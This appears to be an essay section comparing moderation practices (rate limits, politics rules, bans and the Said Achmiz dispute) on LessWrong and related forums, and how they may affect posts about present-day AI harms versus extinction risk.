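### Votes and rate limits

Once a post is approved, readers' votes decide how much attention it gets. Under Ruby's guide, readers should upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Members can also cast strong votes, and the size of a vote depends on how much karma the voter has received from others. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. As of May 2023, posts had no agreement vote, but Ruby still asked people to keep their vote on a post separate from whether they agreed with it.

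This system can make a subject less visible without any judgement about quality. A reader may think a post on biased software is accurate and well written but not want more like it. That reader can ignore the post, or even downvote it, and still follow the instructions exactly.

Votes also affect how often someone can post. Raemon introduced automatic limits in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* on 23 June 2023. The table shows the thresholds he gave as of 25 January 2025. "Recent karma" is the total from a user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding the user's own votes.

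| Trigger | Downvoters needed | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total karma below 5 | None | 3 comments a day and 2 posts a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | None | 1 comment a day and 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | None | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma −15 or lower, total 500 or lower | 4 | 1 comment every three days |
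| Karma of −30 or lower on the past month's recent items, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 comment a week |
| Recent karma −15 or lower | 4 | 1 post a week |
| Recent karma −30, −45 or −60, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post every two, three or four weeks |
| Latest post at −15 | 4 | 1 post a week |
| Latest post at −45 | 5 | 1 post every three weeks |

Raemon added a note that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative karma, because the measure of downvotes wasn't good enough to avoid mistakes. Several of the listed limits don't include that condition, so it is unclear which established users they still affect.

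New users have the least protection, because one downvote can take them from 0 to −1 karma. That cuts their limit from three comments a day to one, and from four posts every two weeks to one. Raemon accepted that this would sometimes be unfair to people who posted in good faith. He compared it to being caught by a spam filter, with the chance to try again the next day.

Requiring several downvoters is meant to stop one angry person from silencing an opponent, but it doesn't fully work. Suppose a member's last 20 comments total +10, and two people have each downvoted one of them. Someone whose strong vote counts for 6 points then argues with the member and strongly downvotes two of the member's replies. The total falls to −2, with three downvoters, so the listed thresholds limit the member to one comment an hour. Raemon acknowledged this flaw, noting that frequent writers will collect some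 downvoters even if most readers like their work.

When users complained that the site punished disagreement, Raemon answered that most downvoted posts were badly argued or repeated old debates. He thought members often rewarded a good critique of their own views. But he also thought they tended to upvote weak posts at least a little when they agreed with them, and to downvote weak posts that challenged the majority. If he is right, a poor post that puts present-day harms first will do worse than an equally poor post on superintelligence, though excellent posts on either side do well. He based this on his experience of the site and gave no figures.

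### Frontpage, personal blog and politics

A post can pass review and receive upvotes but still reach few people. Under the 2019 guide, moderators class each post as Frontpage or personal blog, and the main page doesn't show personal blog posts by default. Readers can still find them by changing their settings, following a particular writer or opening a direct link. If the comments on a personal blog post become especially controversial, political or unproductive, moderators may also keep them out of the main page's list of recent discussion. The team didn't want newcomers to see such discussions first, though it did not oppose them.

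The caution about politics is older than LessWrong. In February 2007 Yudkowsky published "Politics is the Mind-Killer" on Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of. He argued that people evolved in small groups where losing a political struggle could be fatal, so they treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument on their own side and attacking every one on the other, because conceding a point feels like betrayal.

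His advice was mainly for people who want to teach good reasoning. If they need a political example, he suggested taking it from the distant past, such as Louis XVI, because a current dispute will make half the audience angry. He thought writers could discuss politics when their topic required it, as long as they avoided needless attacks on a party, and he did not ask anyone to be apolitical. People who cite the title as a reason to ban politics go further than he did.

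The moderators have disagreed about how to apply this guidance. Some time after the 2019 guide, one of them gave a post Frontpage status and Raemon moved it back to the personal blog. He explained that the published guidance told writers to avoid political topics, and this post clearly had not. He said Habryka and Ruby now preferred to judge a post by whether it would still be relevant in years to come, which Habryka thought had been the intention all along. Raemon saw the appeal of that test but thought the rule against politics was too important in practice to give up. He wanted to keep it until the team announced a change.

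The choice of test matters a lot for posts about present-day harms. A post on why software copies the prejudices in its training data could still be useful in ten years, so it might pass Habryka and Ruby's test. But if it deals with sex or race discrimination, it could easily start a political argument, and a moderator who followed Raemon's rule might leave it on the personal blog. A post urging readers to support a bill before Congress would probably fail both tests, and so would a post supporting a bill to reduce extinction risk, if moderators were consistent.

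### Authors' powers, warnings and bans

Some writers can also moderate the discussion under their own posts. In the EA Forum's *how to use the forum* pages, a member of that site's team explained that LessWrong users gain this ability as their karma rises. He believed, though he wasn't certain of the details, that people with very high karma could moderate even their Frontpage posts, while those with very low karma might not be able to moderate even their personal blogs. If he was right, an established writer can moderate a newcomer's criticism under the writer's own post, but the newcomer may be unable to moderate the writer's replies under theirs.

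Ruby's 2023 guide lists four measures for users who make the site worse, in order of severity: a warning, a rate limit, a temporary ban and a full ban. The guide forbids asking others for upvotes and using extra accounts to vote for oneself or evade a moderator's decision. Moderators can also set a rate limit by hand, for instance if someone posts a string of harmless comments to push the downvoted ones out of their last 20.

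Raemon wanted the strictest automatic limits to apply mainly where a moderator would otherwise have imposed a temporary ban. Another moderator preferred limits to bans because people could still complain and take part in discussions of their own posts. Most limits exempt comments on a user's own posts, but those for negative total karma do not. One comment a day is still enough to complain, but not to hold a conversation. These measures apply to individual users, who may lose the ability to discuss every subject, whereas a ban on a topic would apply to everybody.

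### A newcomer's post about hiring software

Suppose the employee whose company uses biased hiring software opens an account and submits a post about it. The weak version of the post is 2,000 words long, and a chatbot wrote most of it. It starts with the history of discrimination, mentions only near the end that the software marks down women, and gives no figures. It also accuses LessWrong of worrying about science fiction while real people suffer.

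The employee wrote all 700 words of the strong version. The first paragraph reports a test with 500 pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex. The software scored the man higher in 310 pairs, the woman higher in 150, and both the same in 40. The employee argues that the software has learned to imitate past managers instead of finding good candidates, and links to earlier LessWrong posts about systems that learn the wrong goal. The employee ends by predicting, with 80% confidence, that hiding applicants' names will not remove the gap.

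| Step | Weak version | Strong version | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First review | Rejected | Approved | Inferred from the rejection reasons |
| Public record | On the rejected list, without a username | Published under the employee's username | Stated rule, given the result of the review |
| Score, if approved | −4 | +12 | Assumed for illustration |
| Rate limit at that score | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks | No newcomer's limit | Stated thresholds of January 2025 |
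| Placement, if approved | Personal blog | Frontpage under one test, personal blog under the other | Inferred from the moderators' disagreement |
| Control over replies | Probably none | Probably none | Inferred from an uncertain account |
| Warning or ban | Unlikely after one post | Unlikely | Inferred from the order of measures |

A moderator could reject the weak version for its AI text alone. If the employee rewrote it by hand, the moderator could still object to the late introduction, the lack of evidence or the failure to address what members had already written about extinction. The same reasons would apply to a rambling, chatbot-written post about superintelligence. The moderator might reject the post while agreeing that the software is unfair and should be fixed.

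If the weak version did get through, its score would make the employee's position worse. If six people replied with questions or criticism, answering them separately at one comment a day would take six days, and most of them would probably have moved on by then. The employee could answer them all in one long comment, but newcomers may not think of that. The post would also be on the personal blog, where few people would see it and vote it back up.

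The strong version would probably avoid these problems, but it could still fail. Researchers have known about biased hiring software for years, so a strict moderator might decide that one more case adds too little. The 500 tests and the link to a familiar problem in AI safety are good answers to that objection. The employee's best chance of reaching the main page may be to emphasise how the software learned the wrong goal and say less about discrimination. A reader who cares about AI ethics could reasonably find this frustrating, because the post would use the women who lost the jobs as an example of an AI safety problem.

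Even on the main page, the strong version might get only three upvotes because most readers came for something else. At one point per ordinary vote, the employee would have 3 karma and still be limited to three comments a day. This would result from readers' priorities rather than a quality filter. None of this requires a rule against present-day harms, and the weak version would almost certainly disappear even without such a rule.

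Because "101-level" and "muddled" are matters of judgement, moderators who disliked the subject could use them as excuses to reject posts about it. Someone could check for this by collecting newcomers' posts on bias and on extinction from both the public list of rejected posts and the main site, hiding which were accepted, and asking independent readers to rate how well they were argued. If posts on bias were rejected more often than posts of similar quality on extinction, the moderators would be filtering by subject, whether or not they meant to.

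## How strict a forum should be with critics and newcomers

A moderator who rejects the employee's weak post about hiring software saves other members from reading it. If the moderator has misjudged the post, those members miss something worthwhile and don't know it. LessWrong's members have argued for years about whether it is worse to be too strict or too lenient, though mostly in disputes over difficult people rather than contentious topics.

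### The case for keeping people out

Yudkowsky's essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", published in 2009 soon after he started LessWrong, describes how good forums decline. A foolish newcomer lowers the quality of discussion a little, or a lot if he posts constantly and writes just well enough that others feel they must correct him. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first. Their departure lowers the quality further and more people leave, though no single fool ever seems bad enough to justify a ban.

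Yudkowsky thought that people who had learned to hate censorship at university overlooked how many people universities keep out. He also thought forums defend themselves badly because people instinctively resist anyone who acts like a chief. He worried less about bad moderators, since unhappy members can leave a website.

Members sometimes hesitate to downvote a comment because they fear they merely disagree with it. Yudkowsky bet that at least nine times out of ten the comment really is poor, but he gave no data. Even if he was right, downvoting every such comment would be a mistake up to one time in ten. Most of the comments wrongly downvoted would probably come from dissenters, because people most easily mistake disagreement for poor quality when a comment challenges what they believe.

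Raemon, who compared a first post to a university application, wrote that a university has undergraduates who are still learning and professors who do original research, but that all of it depends on not admitting everyone. That is a good argument for having a standard. But a university usually tells applicants what grades they need and spends years teaching the people it accepts, and LessWrong does much less of both.

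In a discussion of rate limits, Oliver Habryka wrote that he owes established users an explanation and a chance to change his mind, but owes new users relatively little. After hundreds of hours of giving people individual feedback, he had found that it rarely helps, except with the young and with people still learning English. He also doesn't give credit for effort, because he judges comments by their effect on the discussion. Moderators also have limited time. At the nine rejections a day that a moderator estimated in 2023, giving each person 20 minutes of advice would take three hours a day.

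### What restricted users say

People who receive little explanation often don't know what they did wrong. One rate-limited member guessed that he was being limited for a bad April Fools' joke. He apologised and accepted the limit, but he couldn't be sure he was correcting the right fault.

While the moderators were first trying out rate limits, another member wrote a post complaining about hers. The message she had received about it was mostly a template. The limit covered comments as well as posts, so someone asked whether she could still reply under her own complaint. Raemon, a moderator, thought she had one comment left. He then read her work more closely, decided he no longer stood by the limit, and removed it. Her complaint succeeded only because she could still publish it and he happened to look again.

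A longer argument involved a user with nearly 900 comments and almost 1,000 karma. He said the moderators had punished him before warning him, used vague standards and allowed no appeal. Habryka replied by quoting messages from April 2023 in which the moderators had told the user that most people weren't finding his comments helpful enough. One message included the line "the rate limit is your warning", so the user was right that the penalty came with the warning.

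The same user thought a site about rationality should write down its model of good comments and test it against data. Habryka answered that clear rules encourage people to go as far as the rules allow. He prefers something like case law, in which each decision guides later ones. This is reasonable for judging tone, but it favours people who have been on the forum long enough to know its past decisions.

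The moderators have also disagreed about whether restricted users should be free to speak in discussions of moderation. Raemon wanted to be especially careful about restricting people there, because those discussions affect whether people can speak in future. Ruby thought that users are usually rate-limited for getting in the way of productive conversation, and might do the same in a conversation about moderation.

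Habryka says he tries hard not to build an echo chamber and requires stronger reasons to restrict people who disagree with him. But he is comfortable judging their methods, and thinks LessWrong is probably the wrong place for people who mainly argue from authority, dislike speaking in probabilities or resist breaking things down into mechanisms.

A filter like this can remove conclusions without anyone intending it. A lawyer writing about hiring software may rely on a court's ruling, and a warehouse worker may describe what happened to him. Neither is likely to give a probability. People who learned about AI risk on LessWrong are more likely to write in the style that its moderators recognise as careful. One member similarly worried that moderators would treat disagreement with Yudkowsky as a sign of not having read him.

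### Two users who wanted higher standards

The longest dispute on the site involved two established users, Said Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, who both thought its standards were too low. Achmiz often asked authors to define a term or give an example, and kept asking if the answer didn't satisfy him. He had also built GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site. Sabien had written many highly rated posts, including a guide to good discussion. He wanted moderators to correct misrepresentations within about a day.

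Sabien said Achmiz's style of commenting destroyed places where people could think together. He said he had kept one essay off LessWrong because, at the time, he couldn't exclude Achmiz from the discussion. He later published a post that Raemon read as a thinly veiled campaign against Achmiz, who could not reply under it.

In April 2023 their conflict spread across many posts. In *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)* (2023), Raemon announced that each of them could write two more comments and would then be suspended until he reached an agreement with the moderators. Each could credibly commit to changing his behaviour, accept a technical limit, or stop commenting on other people's posts.

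Raemon thought both men obeyed explicit rules and contributed a lot, but were trying to be good members of a kind of forum that LessWrong was not trying to become. He said this kind of problem is hard to moderate because, if moderators act only on comments that score at least 3 out of 10 for bad behaviour, someone who repeatedly scores 2.9 never triggers a response, although the total effect may be worse than one outburst. Anyone who objects will seem to be overreacting to a single comment. Raemon thought this had partly happened to Sabien, whose response was out of proportion but pointed to a real pattern.

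The discussion ran to 560 comments, and Raemon expected to spend about 40 hours on the matter that week. The moderators limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Raemon wanted a public assurance from Sabien that he would not take down all his posts again. Raemon also wanted other members to feel safe from long conflicts with Sabien, and he told Sabien not to expect the fast intervention he was asking for.

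### The three-year ban

Two years later, Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, banned Achmiz for three years. The site's podcast, LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), dates the announcement to 22 August 2025. Habryka wrote that he had spent around 100 hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to comment in a way he considered good for the site. He gave several reasons:

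- A critical question takes much less time to ask than to answer. He guessed that the ratio was about one to five, so a critic who spent two minutes on each of 12 questions would cost the author two hours.
- Achmiz's comments often seemed to imply that an author had done something shameful. When people objected, he said he was only discussing the subject.
- Few people vote deep inside a long thread, so a small group could make it look as though the whole site agreed with Achmiz. Habryka had not examined the votes and wasn't confident about this.
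- Achmiz behaved better for some months after the 2023 limit, but then again called for the censure of authors who barred him from their posts.

Habryka also borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. If a thief gains $100 and the police catch one thief in five, the fine has to exceed $500 for theft to lose money on average. Veiled hostility is hard to prove, so he thought it needed a harsher penalty than open hostility. But moderators are also more likely to see veiled hostility where there is none, and a harsher penalty makes that mistake worse.

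Habryka considered recruiting independent judges but decided against it. He thought they would care less than he did about the result, and that committees tend to produce decisions that are easy to defend rather than good ones. So the moderator who had argued with Achmiz for years also judged him. Habryka gave Achmiz a comment thread for two weeks and offered to add a statement from him to the announcement.

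Achmiz said in the thread that he and Habryka simply disagreed about how to run a forum, whereas Habryka described the disagreement as Achmiz's failure to learn. Achmiz denied calling for anyone's censure and said that moderators had started most of the enormous threads about him. Instead of a ban, he suggested a better way for users to ignore each other, explicit rules against certain comments, or separate areas with different standards of rigour.

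Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written over 100 posts for the site, published a much longer defence in May 2026, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (Davis, 2026). He challenged Habryka's claim that many leading authors had named Achmiz as a top reason they didn't want to post or comment. Habryka had earlier listed Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among the discouraged authors, but Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz, and Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had turned from negative to positive.

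Benjamin Hoffman, another author who had argued with Achmiz, also denied in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that this was a major reason he left. Someone replied that Hoffman's conflicts with Achmiz and Sabien had looked like roughly the cause.

Raemon had nonetheless counted seven complaints from users with at least 2,000 karma, one of whom gave Achmiz as the reason for leaving. Sabien's case is also clear, and Achmiz accepted it once Habryka found the quotation. The evidence suggests that many people found Achmiz unpleasant, but it only weakly supports the claim that he drove away many leading authors. Habryka said the complaints had not decided the matter and that his own experience of Achmiz was enough, so the ban depended heavily on how Habryka read Achmiz's tone.

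Davis thought a ban from the whole site was unnecessary because authors could already exclude Achmiz from their own posts, and eight had done so. But an author needs 50 karma to exclude someone from a personal blog post and 2,000 on the Frontpage, so newcomers, who may be the most easily discouraged, can't use the tool.

In a comment on *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, a user objected that authors could remove comments or shut someone out of a post without leaving a public trace, so readers might assume that the missing person had no answer. Achmiz had sometimes continued such discussions in his own space on the site. Davis considered this a reasonable way to reply, while Habryka saw some of it as punishing authors for using their powers.

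The moderators' response to criticism of the ban was mixed. A user called Sting asked which leading authors Achmiz had driven away, and the question earned 48 karma from 19 votes. Habryka removed it from the site's lists and turned it into a comment under his announcement, because he didn't want to spend another 100 hours on the subject. Saving time is a good reason for him not to reply, but a poor reason to make the question harder for others to discuss. The site did later publish Davis's 18,000-word attack on the decision.

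### Whether harsh but competent criticism helps

An exchange from 2018 shows why people disagree about Achmiz. Hoffman wrote a post about how to explain things, with yeast as his example. Achmiz commented by quoting two passages side by side and adding only "Hm." Davis thinks Achmiz was pointing out a mistake in Hoffman's argument. Habryka cites the comment as an example of one that reads like an implied accusation.

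Hoffman then claimed that a reader of the post could make cider. Achmiz, an accomplished baker, cited instructions as evidence that the naive method gives poor results. By his own count, he wrote over a dozen further comments, totaling nearly 6,000 words, and Habryka called one of them great at the time. Hoffman eventually gave up in frustration. The exchange was useful to readers who wanted to make cider, but it wasn't the discussion Hoffman wanted.

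A commenter on Davis's post distinguished between correcting a minor error and missing an obvious meaning. Suppose the employee writes that the software scored the man higher in 310 of 500 pairs, or 64%. The right figure is 62%, and a critic who says so helps everyone, even though the argument still holds. But if the employee writes that the software "prefers men", a critic who replies that software has no preferences has missed the obvious meaning and is wasting everyone's time.

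It can be hard to decide whether a critic's objection is trivial. Davis suspects that many authors call an objection trivial because they don't want to hear it, and thinks votes can deal with the objections that really are trivial. Votes do this fairly well for a first comment that many people read, but less well 20 replies later, when hardly anyone is still voting.

Davis also argues that banning persistent critics selects for authors who don't care whether they are right. But keeping a harsh critic can drive away good authors. Suppose he slightly improves 50 posts a year, but two good authors who would each have written ten stop writing because of him. Readers can see the 50 improvements but not the 20 missing posts. The forum may be worse off if all 20 would have been excellent, or better off if most would have been careless.

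Personal accounts show that the same critic can attract some people and put off others, but not which group is larger. In July 2025 one member predicted that the site would lose about 5% of its value to them without Achmiz. They later said its value had fallen, though they weren't sure how much the ban had to do with it. Because Achmiz is active there, another person now rarely takes part in a community they like, although they don't dislike him.

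A forum can probably withstand harsher criticism once it has plenty of authors. Raemon thought LessWrong was less fragile in 2023 than in 2018, when he had feared that annoying commenters could kill it. Achmiz's suggestion of separate areas also seems sensible, because authors could ask for severe criticism without imposing it on newcomers. But moderators would have another boundary to enforce, and the authors who most need severe criticism may not choose it.

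The dispute was about how Achmiz argued, not about AI, but the precedent could affect people who put present-day harms first. Habryka wrote that moderators need some authority to "police the vibe" of comments, even when they can't fully explain what is wrong with the wording. A sceptic who keeps asking believers for real examples of an AI trying to take over could easily come across as sneering, and so could a believer who keeps asking AI ethicists how large each harm is.

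When Davis was openly scornful, accusing the moderators of pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that such language could get him banned if he used it elsewhere on the site. Habryka has also said that rudeness is often appropriate, and that part of his job is to steer what people are rude about. This gives him considerable power over which views members may mock. Nothing in the dispute shows that he uses it to protect fears of extinction from ridicule, but the rule would allow it.

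### Studies of other platforms

LessWrong has published little evidence about its own restrictions. Habryka's impression was that the automatic limits had only a minor overall effect. He also found limits much easier to reverse than bans. Research on larger sites offers some guidance.

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied comments on four news sites. It compared users whose comments were similar in quality, as estimated from the text, but had received very different votes. Users who got bad votes went on to write more, their later comments were worse, and they voted more harshly on other people's comments. Good votes did not lead people to write better. Users who got no reaction were the most likely to leave.

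If LessWrong's users behave the same way, downvotes alone could make a bad commenter worse, and a rate limit would at least stop him from posting more. But the researchers didn't assign votes at random, so unmeasured differences between the users may explain part of the result. People who argue under news stories may also react differently from people who came to a forum to improve their reasoning. The finding about silence suggests that the employee with the strong post may leave after getting three upvotes and no replies.

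In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, Matias (2019) describes a randomised experiment in Reddit's science community, which had over 13 million subscribers. Randomly chosen discussions opened with a notice of the community's rules. The notice raised newcomers' compliance with the rules by more than 8 percentage points and increased their participation by 70% on average.

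This is stronger evidence than Cheng and colleagues' comparison, because the notice was randomly assigned to discussions. The result should apply best to rules that a newcomer can follow immediately, such as LessWrong's rule about labelling AI text. A notice against "101-level" posts would probably help less, because a beginner can't easily tell whether a post is too basic.

There is also some evidence against Habryka's view that feedback rarely helps. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining a removal was associated with lower odds of later removals. Explanations from software seemed to work about as well as those from people. Moderators may have given explanations more often to users who looked promising, which would exaggerate the benefit. Still, a short automatic explanation takes far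 less of a moderator's time than 20 minutes of personal advice.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested showing people the relevant rules earlier, while they were still writing. In a randomised experiment across 33 Reddit communities, this increased the number of posts that moderators left up and reduced the moderators' work. LessWrong could copy the method for its simpler rules. Neither study shows how strict a forum should be about quality, because both mostly measure whether people followed rules that moderators had already chosen.

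### Whether a shared forum narrows the list of risks

Even a forum with helpful explanations and fair moderators could narrow what its members take seriously. Ahmed, who criticised the 2023 summit's idea of safety, examined this possibility with four colleagues in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the habits and institutions through which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues argued that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, and that members carry the resulting ideas into companies, universities and government.

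A forum that gives users with more karma stronger votes can come to favour one view even if its moderators reject nothing. Suppose a student notices that posts about an AI takeover get the most karma. She writes one, gains attention, wins a place on a training programme and later gets a job in the field. Her votes now count for more, and she uses them on similar posts. Another student writes well about wrongful arrests, gets three upvotes and goes elsewhere. After several years of this, most of the powerful votes belong to people who think a takeover is the main danger.

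The same pattern could arise without the forum changing anyone's mind. People who already fear a takeover have more reason to join LessWrong, and people who care most about wrongful arrests may prefer another site. Ahmed and colleagues describe institutions and don't track individuals' opinions over time, so they can't separate these explanations. That would require asking people what worries them before they join and again a few years later.

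The forums' influence on research is also limited, since most of the 2026 conference papers on AI safety have no visible link to the old community. LessWrong's culture probably matters more in the training programmes and advisory jobs that grew up around it.

It also matters whether people whom LessWrong excludes have somewhere comparable to go. Davis points out that in 2017 Habryka supported relaunching the site partly because he thought the community needed a single place where its members would read and answer one another. In the ban announcement, he said people who disliked how he ran LessWrong could use one of the many other places on the internet. A banned critic can start a blog, but may no longer reach the people being criticized.

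## How other forums treat politics and present-day AI harms

Someone who gives up on LessWrong can still reach some of the same readers on the EA Forum, the AI Alignment Forum or r/ControlProblem. None of the four sites has a written rule against posts on present-day harms, based on the EA Forum's guide as of 30 September 2026, the Alignment Forum's 2021 guidelines, r/ControlProblem's rules from around the end of 2024, and LessWrong's rules up to March 2026. The Reddit moderators may have changed that subreddit's rules since then.

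Their other rules can still affect where a post on bias appears and which opinions it can express.

### Politics on the EA Forum

EA Forum staff ask for writing that is kind, honest and relevant to the discussion. They may delete needlessly rude writing and warn or ban the person responsible, and they enforce these norms more firmly on sensitive topics. Their on-topic rule applies mostly to adverts and digressions. The forum exists for "discussions about improving the world", which is broad enough to include discussions of biased hiring software.

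A newcomer's first post generally stays off the Frontpage until an administrator has checked that it isn't spam and doesn't break the norms. LessWrong's moderators also ask whether a first post is well argued and adds something new. The EA Forum's staff would rather see an idea in imperfect form than not see it at all, so the employee's weak post about hiring software might be approved there. The employee would have to say at the top that a chatbot wrote most of it, because the forum requires this when more than 10% of a post is AI text. The employee might also get a warning for complaining that the forum's members worry about science fiction while real people suffer, since the staff ask people not to sneer.

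The forum's policy on politics dates from August 2020. It sends two kinds of post to the personal blog:

- Posts for or against a political candidate. This includes neutral requests for opinions about one, because the answers tend to turn into campaigning.
- Posts on policies that have only a weak connection with the movement's main causes. The staff's example is a candidate's position on gun rights.

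Posts on policies directly connected to a main cause, such as a campaign to increase Canada's development aid, can stay on the Frontpage.

The rule about candidates applies equally to both sides of the scope dispute. A post that asks readers to vote for a candidate belongs on the personal blog, whether the reason is that she fears extinction from AI or that she wants to ban biased software.

The rule about policies is harder to apply. A bill that requires safety tests for the most powerful models is clearly connected to AI safety, one of the movement's main causes, but a bill that requires companies to audit hiring software might count as AI policy or as employment law. A moderator who accepts Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety would leave a post about the hiring bill on the Frontpage, while one who relies on the forum's own *AI safety* page, which mentions only existential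 risks, might move it. The choice of definition could therefore affect how many people read the post.

Writers have some protection against moderators' mistakes. The moderators tell writers when they remove something, discuss whether a revised version would be acceptable, and take appeals through a form that can be filled in anonymously. They were also working on a process for someone outside the moderation team to review every appeal.

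### Why posts about the movement have their own section

In early 2023 the EA Forum's staff worried that discussion of effective altruism itself was crowding out other subjects. Members were arguing about the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, and about several other scandals.

The staff thought the voting system favoured these arguments because almost everyone had an opinion on them. Suppose 1,000 people visit the forum in a week, and 60 of them know enough about biosecurity to follow a technical report on detecting new diseases. If half of them upvote the report, it gets 30 votes. All 1,000 can follow a post about a scandal, so it gets 100 votes if only one reader in ten upvotes it. The scandal post then ranks higher, even if the specialists got far more out of the report than anyone got out of the post.

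The staff had already tried several remedies. Readers could filter out topics, but most people never changed their settings. The staff showed new users fewer posts about the movement by default and picked out good posts on other subjects. They also tested separate areas for a few topics, but hardly anyone used them.

On 10 February 2023, *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023) announced a test lasting about a month. Posts that mattered mainly to the movement itself would get a "Community" tag and appear in their own section further down the main page. The list of recent discussions would also hide comments on these posts by default. Moderators and their helpers would apply the tag. Authors couldn't remove it, because the staff feared that people would try to keep their posts out of the section.

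Most replies to Lizka and colleagues were favourable, but some users objected. One wrote that if people keep returning to a subject, it must matter to them, and that moving it elsewhere can make them feel silenced. Another worried that criticism of effective altruism would automatically get "second-class status". This was a reasonable concern, since such criticism is usually about the movement itself and so would usually be moved.

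In March the staff decided to keep the section and showed only its heading unless a reader opened it. They reported overwhelmingly positive feedback and no collapse in important arguments, one of which had drawn 159 comments. This is somewhat reassuring, but interest in the scandals might have changed over those weeks anyway. One user pointed out that comparing activity before and after the change couldn't show what caused any difference, and suggested testing such changes on a random group of users.

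The staff also considered keeping organisations' updates in the main list. They decided against it because an organisation's good news would then have been more prominent than criticism of the same organisation.

An older rule, in *The Frontpage/Community distinction*, was stricter. If someone raised a Community topic in a comment on a Frontpage post, moderators would remove the comment, send the text back with their reasons, and encourage the commenter to start a separate discussion.

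The Community section isn't about AI, but it could affect people who put present-day harms first. A report on how hiring software treats women is about the world, so it should stay in the main list. A post arguing that effective altruists wrongly ignore such software is partly about the movement, so a moderator could easily move it to the Community section. Someone making both points would probably do better to write two posts, so that the evidence about the software stays where most people will see it.

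### When AI safety is the subject that crowds others out

A newcomer who had found the EA Forum through a workshop was surprised that at least six of the 11 posts on its main page were clearly about AI, although the movement listed ten areas of interest. The newcomer thought AI was a fad, and had expected the movement's leaders to use the excitement to draw attention to more pressing problems. Someone else said that people who joined after hearing about a range of causes might feel that the "wall of AI" was a bait and switch.

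This resembles the distraction argument, but the neglected subjects are poverty, animal welfare and other causes outside AI. A reader who thinks the forum has too much about AI might not welcome a post on biased software either. The forum lets readers hide topics, so people who hide AI safety because they are tired of reading about extinction would also miss a post on bias tagged "AI safety".

Six of the 11 posts on the main page that day, or 55%, were about AI. In a 2024 survey of people in the movement, 31% chose AI risk as their top priority and 29% chose global poverty and health, so AI got more space than members' priorities would suggest. But 11 posts from one day is a tiny sample, and between 86% and 96% of the people surveyed were at least somewhat concerned about AI risk. Members may also enjoy debating AI online more than they enjoy debating malaria.

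In March 2023 AI safety became the most common topic of new posts on the forum, and it remained so for the rest of the year. Yet the share of posts on animal welfare also rose, from 7.9% to 13.9%, as did the share on global health and development, from 9.9% to 14.7%. The shares can all rise because most posts have several tags. Total posting fell during the year, so the number of posts on global health and development may have grown less than their share did, and the usual December appeals for donations probably contributed to the rise. Still, there is no sign in these figures that AI safety pushed these two causes off the forum that year, and posts about the movement itself declined the most.

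Some members want more discussion of AI. One proposal is for about half of the movement's public online debate to be about how society should adapt to AGI, including problems that the term "AI safety" doesn't normally cover. That could make room for some present-day harms that may grow as AI improves, but people who miss the posts on malaria would like the forum even less.

### How a post reaches the Alignment Forum

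The Alignment Forum covers only the alignment of "transformatively powerful" AI, so it doesn't need a rule against present-day harms. Its *Welcome & FAQ!* gives the staff's rule of thumb, which is that a thought is welcome if the writer would raise it at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab. Posts on wrongful arrests and campaign leaflets about extinction both fall outside the forum's scope.

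People who aren't among the forum's few members have two ways in:

1. Post on LessWrong and hope that an Alignment Forum member or an administrator promotes the post.
2. Submit to the Alignment Forum directly. The post goes up on LessWrong at the same time, and the staff decide within three days whether to accept it. If they reject it, they give at least one sentence of explanation and the post stays on LessWrong.

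The staff decide partly by the response on LessWrong. If several Alignment Forum members are already discussing a post there, it probably belongs on both sites. These instructions date from 2021, before LessWrong tightened its screening, so a complete newcomer today would presumably need approval from LessWrong's moderators as well.

The founders kept the forum closed because almost all the researchers they consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open one, where they expected the discussion to be poor. Some users have complained that outsiders can't tell how members are chosen. An administrator once listed three usual routes: writing comments that members promote, being known for good work on alignment, and attending an event whose participants the organisers wanted as members. Someone who studies bias for a civil rights group probably wouldn't get in by any of these routes, however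 good their research.

In a survey, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see each type of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the forum published one post a day, a 1 meant about one post a year and a 5 meant a third of all posts.

| Type of post | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| New theoretical research on alignment | 4.4 |
| New alignment research using machine learning | 4.2 |
| Formal work on interesting topics that may or may not bear on alignment | 3.5 |
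| Interesting technical ideas that clearly don't concern alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasts of when AGI will arrive | 2.2 |

Nobody asked about bias or fairness. But these readers were no keener on AGI forecasts, which many people who fear extinction find very important, than on technical ideas unrelated to alignment. They seem to have wanted specialist research more than warnings of catastrophe, so a mathematical paper that used the hiring software to show how a system learns the wrong goal might interest them more than another warning.

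### What r/ControlProblem asks of sceptics

In their rules around the end of 2024, r/ControlProblem's moderators told people unfamiliar with the subject to read at least one introductory text before posting. They applied this especially to posts that claimed to solve the control problem or dismissed it as a non-issue, and added that "such posts aren't welcome". They also told people to be respectful, stay on topic, and avoid posting "random ML model outputs or political propaganda".

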